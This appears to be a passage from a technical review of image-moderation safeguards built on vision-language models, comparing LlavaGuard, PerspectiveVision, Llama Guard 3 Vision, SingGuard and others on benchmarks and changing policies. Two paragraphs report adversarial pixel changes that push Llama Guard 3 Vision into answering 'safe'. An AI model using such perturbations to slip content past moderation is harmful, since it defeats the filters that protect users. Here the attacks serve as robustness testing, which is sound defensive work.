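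Even on images that the annotators had rated clearly safe or clearly unsafe, the untuned model's balanced accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 93.9% for LlavaGuard. Helff and colleagues observed that the untuned model usually described an image correctly but didn't take the policy into account. The labelled hateful memes in LLaVA-OneVision's training data were evidently not enough to teach the model to apply a general safety policy.

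### The policy exception score

To measure how well a model adapts to an altered policy, the researchers calculated the policy exception rate (PER), the share of exempted images that the model correctly calls safe. They combined it with balanced accuracy (Acc) in a policy exception score:

PES = (2 × PER × Acc) ÷ (PER + Acc)

The untuned 0.5-billion-parameter model has a PES of 68.07, higher than the 66.03 of the untuned 7-billion-parameter model. Solving the formula for PER shows why:

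PER = (PES × Acc) ÷ (2 × Acc − PES) = (68.07 × 52.00) ÷ (104.00 − 68.07) ≈ 98.5%

The small model classifies nearly every exception correctly because it labels nearly everything safe. A program that always output "safe" would have a PER of 100%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a PES of 66.7.

Comparing PER with recall is more informative. A model that ignores exemptions gives an image the same answer under both policies. Every unsafe image it flags becomes a mistake once the policy exempts the category, and every one it misses becomes a correct answer. Its recall and PER should therefore add up to about 100%, while a perfect model's would add up to 200%:

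| Model | Recall | PER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 4.2% | 98.5% | 103% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 29.2% | 72.2% | 101% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 45.2% | 54.8% | 100% |
| ImageGuard, another tuned safeguard | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 82.2% | 138% |
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 86.7% | 85.6% | 172% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 91.4% | 88.9% | 180% |

By this measure, the untuned LLaVA models hardly responded to the exemptions, while LlavaGuard usually followed them. ImageGuard shows that safety training alone doesn't produce this ability, so LlavaGuard probably gained it from the altered policies in its training data.

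But these exemptions are easy to follow. Each one names a whole category in standard wording that LlavaGuard was trained on, so the model may only have learned to match the image's category against the exempt list. That would fit the tests by Lu and colleagues, in which LlavaGuard did well on rules about visible content and poorly on rules about purpose.

### Other images and human agreement

LlavaGuard's training and test images come from the same sources, and the same team labelled them under the same policy. A high test score could therefore partly reflect how the team chose and labelled images.

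Helff and colleagues addressed this objection by applying LlavaGuard to other image collections, including ImageNet, COCO and AI-generated pictures. Three colleagues each checked 105 of LlavaGuard's assessments. They agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales.

This is some evidence that LlavaGuard works on unfamiliar images, but the method favours the model. The participants read LlavaGuard's verdict and reasons before deciding whether the verdict was correct, which may have swayed them. The 88% also combines safe and unsafe ratings, so a model that called everything safe would get high agreement if most of the pictures were harmless. The participants did not check the untuned LLaVA's answers, so there is no baseline.

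The researchers' audit of ImageNet gives a better idea of how many false alarms to expect. LlavaGuard rated about 20,000 of the 1.3 million pictures unsafe. Even if all of these ratings were wrong, its false-alarm rate would be only about 1.5%, compared with 9.7% on the test set, which is harder because its safe samples include near-violations and exempted images. The untuned LLaVA flagged 23,000 ImageNet pictures, but these included only 22% of those that LlavaGuard flagged.

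### The same labels on other benchmarks

Piao and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with QwenGuard-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on LlavaGuard's data. They also trained a version of their own on the same data with reinforcement learning:

| Model | LlavaGuard's test | UnsafeBench | Five changing policies | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
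| QwenGuard-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on LlavaGuard's own test by 27 points, but on UnsafeBench by only two. QwenGuard did worse than the untuned model on the test with five policies, even though the images came from a familiar source: that test uses LlavaGuard's test images and edited copies of them. QwenGuard had apparently learned one policy too firmly to apply a different one.

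QwenGuard had also lost some of its ability to follow other instructions. When asked how many cars were approaching and told to answer with a letter, it returned a safety report on the street. Its score on BLINK, a multiple-choice test, fell from 54.7 to 12.1. Guessing would score much higher than that, so many of its answers must have been in the wrong format.

In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes its own answers and training favours those with the correct label, so it doesn't have to copy LlavaGuard's style or report format. This version scored lower on LlavaGuard's test but nearly 19 points higher on UnsafeBench, and it kept its general ability. Training on the labels can therefore improve judgements on other datasets, but ordinary fine-tuning missed most of that improvement.

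Descriptions of harm can help even without "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Piao and colleagues collected about 100,000 unsafe images and had Qwen2.5-VL caption them. The captions tended to leave out explicit details, so a second model restored them. Training on the uncorrected captions raised the UnsafeBench score from 41.7 to 53.2, and training on the corrected ones raised it to 67.0. Adding reinforcement learning with labels brought it to 72.2. Always answering "unsafe" would score about 57, so the corrected captions did more than make the model flag more images. However, selecting the unsafe images was itself a form of labelling.

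### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 7B on 80% of UnsafeBench, and called the result PerspectiveVision. As with LlavaGuard, they varied the policy in the prompt. They made two examples from each unsafe image. In the first, the list of banned categories included the image's category. In the second, the list left that category out, so the correct answer was "safe".

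They tested it on the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench and on five external datasets. Two of the comparison classifiers use CLIP without a language model. One is a set of small networks trained on CLIP's image features, and the other adjusts the text vectors with which CLIP compares an image:

| Classifier | F1 on UnsafeBench | Published average F1 on external data | Simple mean of the five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
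| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V, not fine-tuned | 0.717 | 0.830 | 0.789 |
| CLIP with small networks | 0.859 | 0.752 | 0.703 |
| CLIP with adjusted text vectors | 0.687 | 0.802 | 0.802 |

Untuned LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.549 on all of UnsafeBench, so fine-tuning helped with images from the same source. The gain on the external datasets is unknown because Qu and colleagues did not test the untuned model on them.

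The external average is also weaker evidence than it appears. Three of the five datasets, on pornography, self-harm and violent behaviour, seem to contain only unsafe images. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a perfect F1 on them, so they measure recall but not false alarms.

The other two datasets are harder. On SMID, CLIP with adjusted text vectors scored 0.623, PerspectiveVision 0.557 and GPT-4V 0.532. On a set of 800 AI-generated images, PerspectiveVision scored highest at 0.675, compared with 0.577 for GPT-4V. It probably benefited from its training data, about half of which is AI-generated.

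Fine-tuning also made LLaVA harder to fool with tiny changes to an image's pixels. On UnsafeBench, PerspectiveVision kept 95% of its correct answers after such changes, while untuned LLaVA kept 67–73%.

### Learning from similar memes

*Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage method. The first stage uses LoRA to train the model to answer "hateful" or "benign". It also trains a small added network to turn the model's final internal vector into an embedding, a vector designed for comparing memes, and a simple classifier to label memes from that embedding.

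In the second stage, the large model stays fixed and only the small network and the classifier continue to learn. For each meme, the software finds a very similar training meme with the same label and a very similar one with the opposite label. For the hateful meme about Norwegians and pigs, the second might be the same photograph with a harmless caption. Training then reduces

Loss = −ln[e^s₊ ÷ (e^s₊ + e^s₋)]

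where s₊ is the meme's similarity to the example with the same label and s₋ its similarity to the one with the opposite label. If s₊ is 0.6 and s₋ is 0.8, the loss is 0.80. If training changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. Memes that look alike but mean different things therefore move apart.

Mei and colleagues trained and tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on six datasets separately. The last column shows an earlier version of the retrieval method that uses CLIP without a language model. All figures are accuracies:

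| Dataset | Untuned LLaVA | Ordinary fine-tuning | Retrieval-guided LLaVA | Retrieval-guided CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 57.6% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 48.6% | 79.1% | 88.2% | 87.0% |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 58.3% | 73.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Harm-P (US politics) | 61.6% | 82.8% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| MultiOFF (offensive memes) | 59.6% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 67.1% |
| PrideMM (LGBTQ+ Pride) | 63.4% | 73.2% | 78.1% | 76.3% |
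| Average | 58.2% | 75.9% | 81.2% | 79.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added almost 18 points on average, and the retrieval method added another five, so most of the improvement came from training on labelled memes rather than from the choice of method. With the retrieval method, LLaVA scored less than two points higher than CLIP, so its language model contributed little once there were thousands of labelled examples.

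Another approach leaves the large model untuned and trains only smaller ones. In *Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025), a general vision-language model writes a three-sentence interpretation of each meme, and a separate classifier learns from both the meme and the interpretation. This method beat seven earlier systems on three datasets. Human moderators can also read the interpretation, although it may be wrong.

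### Memes from an unfamiliar dataset

New memes appear constantly, so a useful detector has to work on kinds that its training data didn't include. Mei and colleagues simulated this by training on one dataset and testing on another. They trained on Hateful Memes when testing on the other five datasets, and on HarMeme when testing on Hateful Memes.

For the retrieval method, they gave the trained model labelled examples from the new dataset without updating its weights. It found the most similar examples and took a vote, with closer ones counting for more:

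| Tested on | Untuned LLaVA | Fine-tuned on another dataset | Retrieval with new labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 57.6% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| HarMeme | 48.6% | 48.5% | 81.9% |
| MAMI | 58.3% | 61.1% | 74.5% |
| Harm-P | 61.6% | 55.2% | 67.3% |
| MultiOFF | 59.6% | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| PrideMM | 63.4% | 58.1% | 68.8% |
| Average | 58.2% | 57.5% | 70.0% |

On average, ordinary fine-tuning on one dataset did not improve a model's results on another. A model trained on attacks against religious or ethnic groups evidently had not learned an idea of harm general enough to cover memes about COVID-19.

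The retrieval results are much better, but they are not zero-shot, because the method uses labels from the new dataset. A further test with Qwen2-VL-7B shows how much these labels matter. After the same two-stage training, the model's written answers were 60.3% accurate on HarMeme and its added classifier 52.2%, while retrieval reached 81.7%. Even when the researchers skipped the first stage, so that the large model had never been trained on memes, retrieval reached 78.1%.

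The large model's existing features therefore already grouped similar memes well, but identifying the harmful groups still required labelled examples of the new kind. This is convenient for a platform because moderators can add examples of a new trend without retraining the model, though someone has to label them first.

### A safeguard built for conversations

Labelled safety data may also fail to help if it teaches a different task. Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations with a chatbot, judging either the user's request, which may include a picture, or the chatbot's reply (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024). Meta trained the 11-billion-parameter model on 22,500 labelled requests and 40,034 labelled replies.

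On Meta's own test, the model caught 91.6% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 1.6% of safe ones. On LlavaGuard's test, it caught 0.56% of unsafe images, or about two of 360, and wrongly flagged no safe ones, so its precision was 100%.

The task explains much of this contrast. Meta's policy bans replies that enable, encourage or endorse a crime or another harm. A photograph of a wound doesn't encourage harm unless a request or a reply uses it for that purpose, so training on this policy does little to teach a model to flag the photograph alone.

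The model may also have learned to rely mostly on text. Chi and colleagues altered the pixels of pictures in harmful conversations to make the model answer "safe". The strongest attack raised the error rate from 21% to 82% when the model was judging requests, but only from 6% to 27% when it was judging replies. The researchers attribute the smaller increase to the model's reliance on the reply. Part of the training data was text-only conversations with dummy images attached, which could have led the model to ignore pictures.

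It doesn't fail equally on all images, however. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, tested it with a different prompt and reported F1 scores of 0.828 on sexual images, 0.188 on violence and 0.003 on weapons. The 0.56% therefore doesn't apply to every kind of image, but it does show that a safeguard that works for conversations can be almost useless for moderating images.

### Safeguards from 2026

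The SingGuard models are trained on far more data, about 600,000 samples with images and 2.5 million with text only. *SingGuard* compares them with other models on six sets of images:

| Model | F1 on UnsafeBench | F1 on Hateful Memes | Average F1 on six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, general model | 0.480 | 0.806 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, general model | 0.721 | 0.839 | 0.797 |
| GPT-5.1, general model | 0.543 | 0.878 | 0.811 |
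| LlavaGuard | 0.578 | 0.659 | 0.781 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, safeguard | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.857 |
| SingGuard-8B, safeguard | 0.788 | 0.857 | 0.910 |

Some of SingGuard's lead comes from training on the same datasets used in the test, including UnsafeBench, although the test images themselves were kept out of training. On Hateful Memes, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than every specialised model. LlavaGuard scored 0.659 there, about what a model that always answered "hateful" would score if half the memes were hateful.

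The SingGuard team also built a larger test with 10,697 unsafe images and 29,966 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. SingGuard-8B flagged 96% of the unsafe images, compared with 50% for Qwen3-VL-8B. But its published precision implies that it also flagged 15% of the harmless ones, compared with 3% for Qwen3-VL-8B. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact safeguard whose training data includes harmless pictures and documents, presumably to limit false alarms.

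SingGuard still has difficulty when policies change. When a new rule banned something that its standard policy allows, its most careful version, which reasons before answering, enforced the rule in 57% of cases, against 38% for the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B. When a change made unsafe content acceptable, the untuned model did slightly better, at 73.8% against 72.2%. Across all types of case, SingGuard's accuracy was 74.2%, against 64.7% for the untuned model.

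Song and colleagues trained their safeguard, PolicyShiftGuard, specifically for this problem. After an initial round of fine-tuning on varied policies, they gave it pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that bans it and one with a policy that allows it. Part of the loss compares the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies:

Pair loss = max(0, m − (s_ban − s_allow))

Here m is the gap the researchers want between the two scores. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 under the stricter policy and 1.6 under the looser one, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero only when the score under the stricter policy is at least one point higher. A model that responds only to the image gives both prompts the same score, so its loss stays at 1.

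The 7-billion-parameter version got both answers right on 72.1% of pairs of opposing policies, compared with 4.8% for the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 9.6% for QwenGuard. Its accuracy was 86.3% under the kinds of policy used in training but 69.9% under new ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, was 78.3% accurate under the new policies, and people were 90% accurate. Training on changing policies helps much more than training on a single policy, but it doesn't fully prepare a model for new ones.

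### Whether general visual training saves labels

If general visual training has already taught LLaVA most of what it needs, a safeguard built on it should need fewer labelled examples. None of these studies tested this directly, but some of their comparisons are relevant.

CLIP has not gone through visual instruction tuning, so its results show what training on labels can achieve without it. When trained on the same UnsafeBench labels, small networks using CLIP's features did slightly better than LLaVA on images from the same source. Across the five external datasets, LLaVA's simple mean was 0.815, and the better of the two CLIP methods had a mean of 0.802. On the six meme datasets, average accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 72.1% for CLIP and 75.9% for LLaVA. These differences suggest that LLaVA has at most a modest advantage, which could come from its language model's text training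 rather than its training on images.

Some successful projects needed few labels, which suggests that a strong starting point helps. LlavaGuard needed fewer than 5,000 training samples, and sparse attention vectors worked on VLGuard with about 20 samples per label. But both projects tested their models on images from the same source as their training data. Much larger collections, such as SingGuard's, are meant to cover more kinds of harm and more policies.

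Training on a few thousand labels also narrowed the gap between the two sizes of LlavaGuard. The larger model led by nine points of balanced accuracy on this test before training and by two afterwards.

A direct experiment would compare two copies of the same LLaVA model, one saved after the alignment stage and one after visual instruction tuning. Researchers could fine-tune each copy on 50, 500 and 5,000 labelled images, then test it on images from another source under a new policy. If the first copy needed 5,000 labels to match the second copy's results with 500, visual instruction tuning would have reduced the number of labels needed by 90%.
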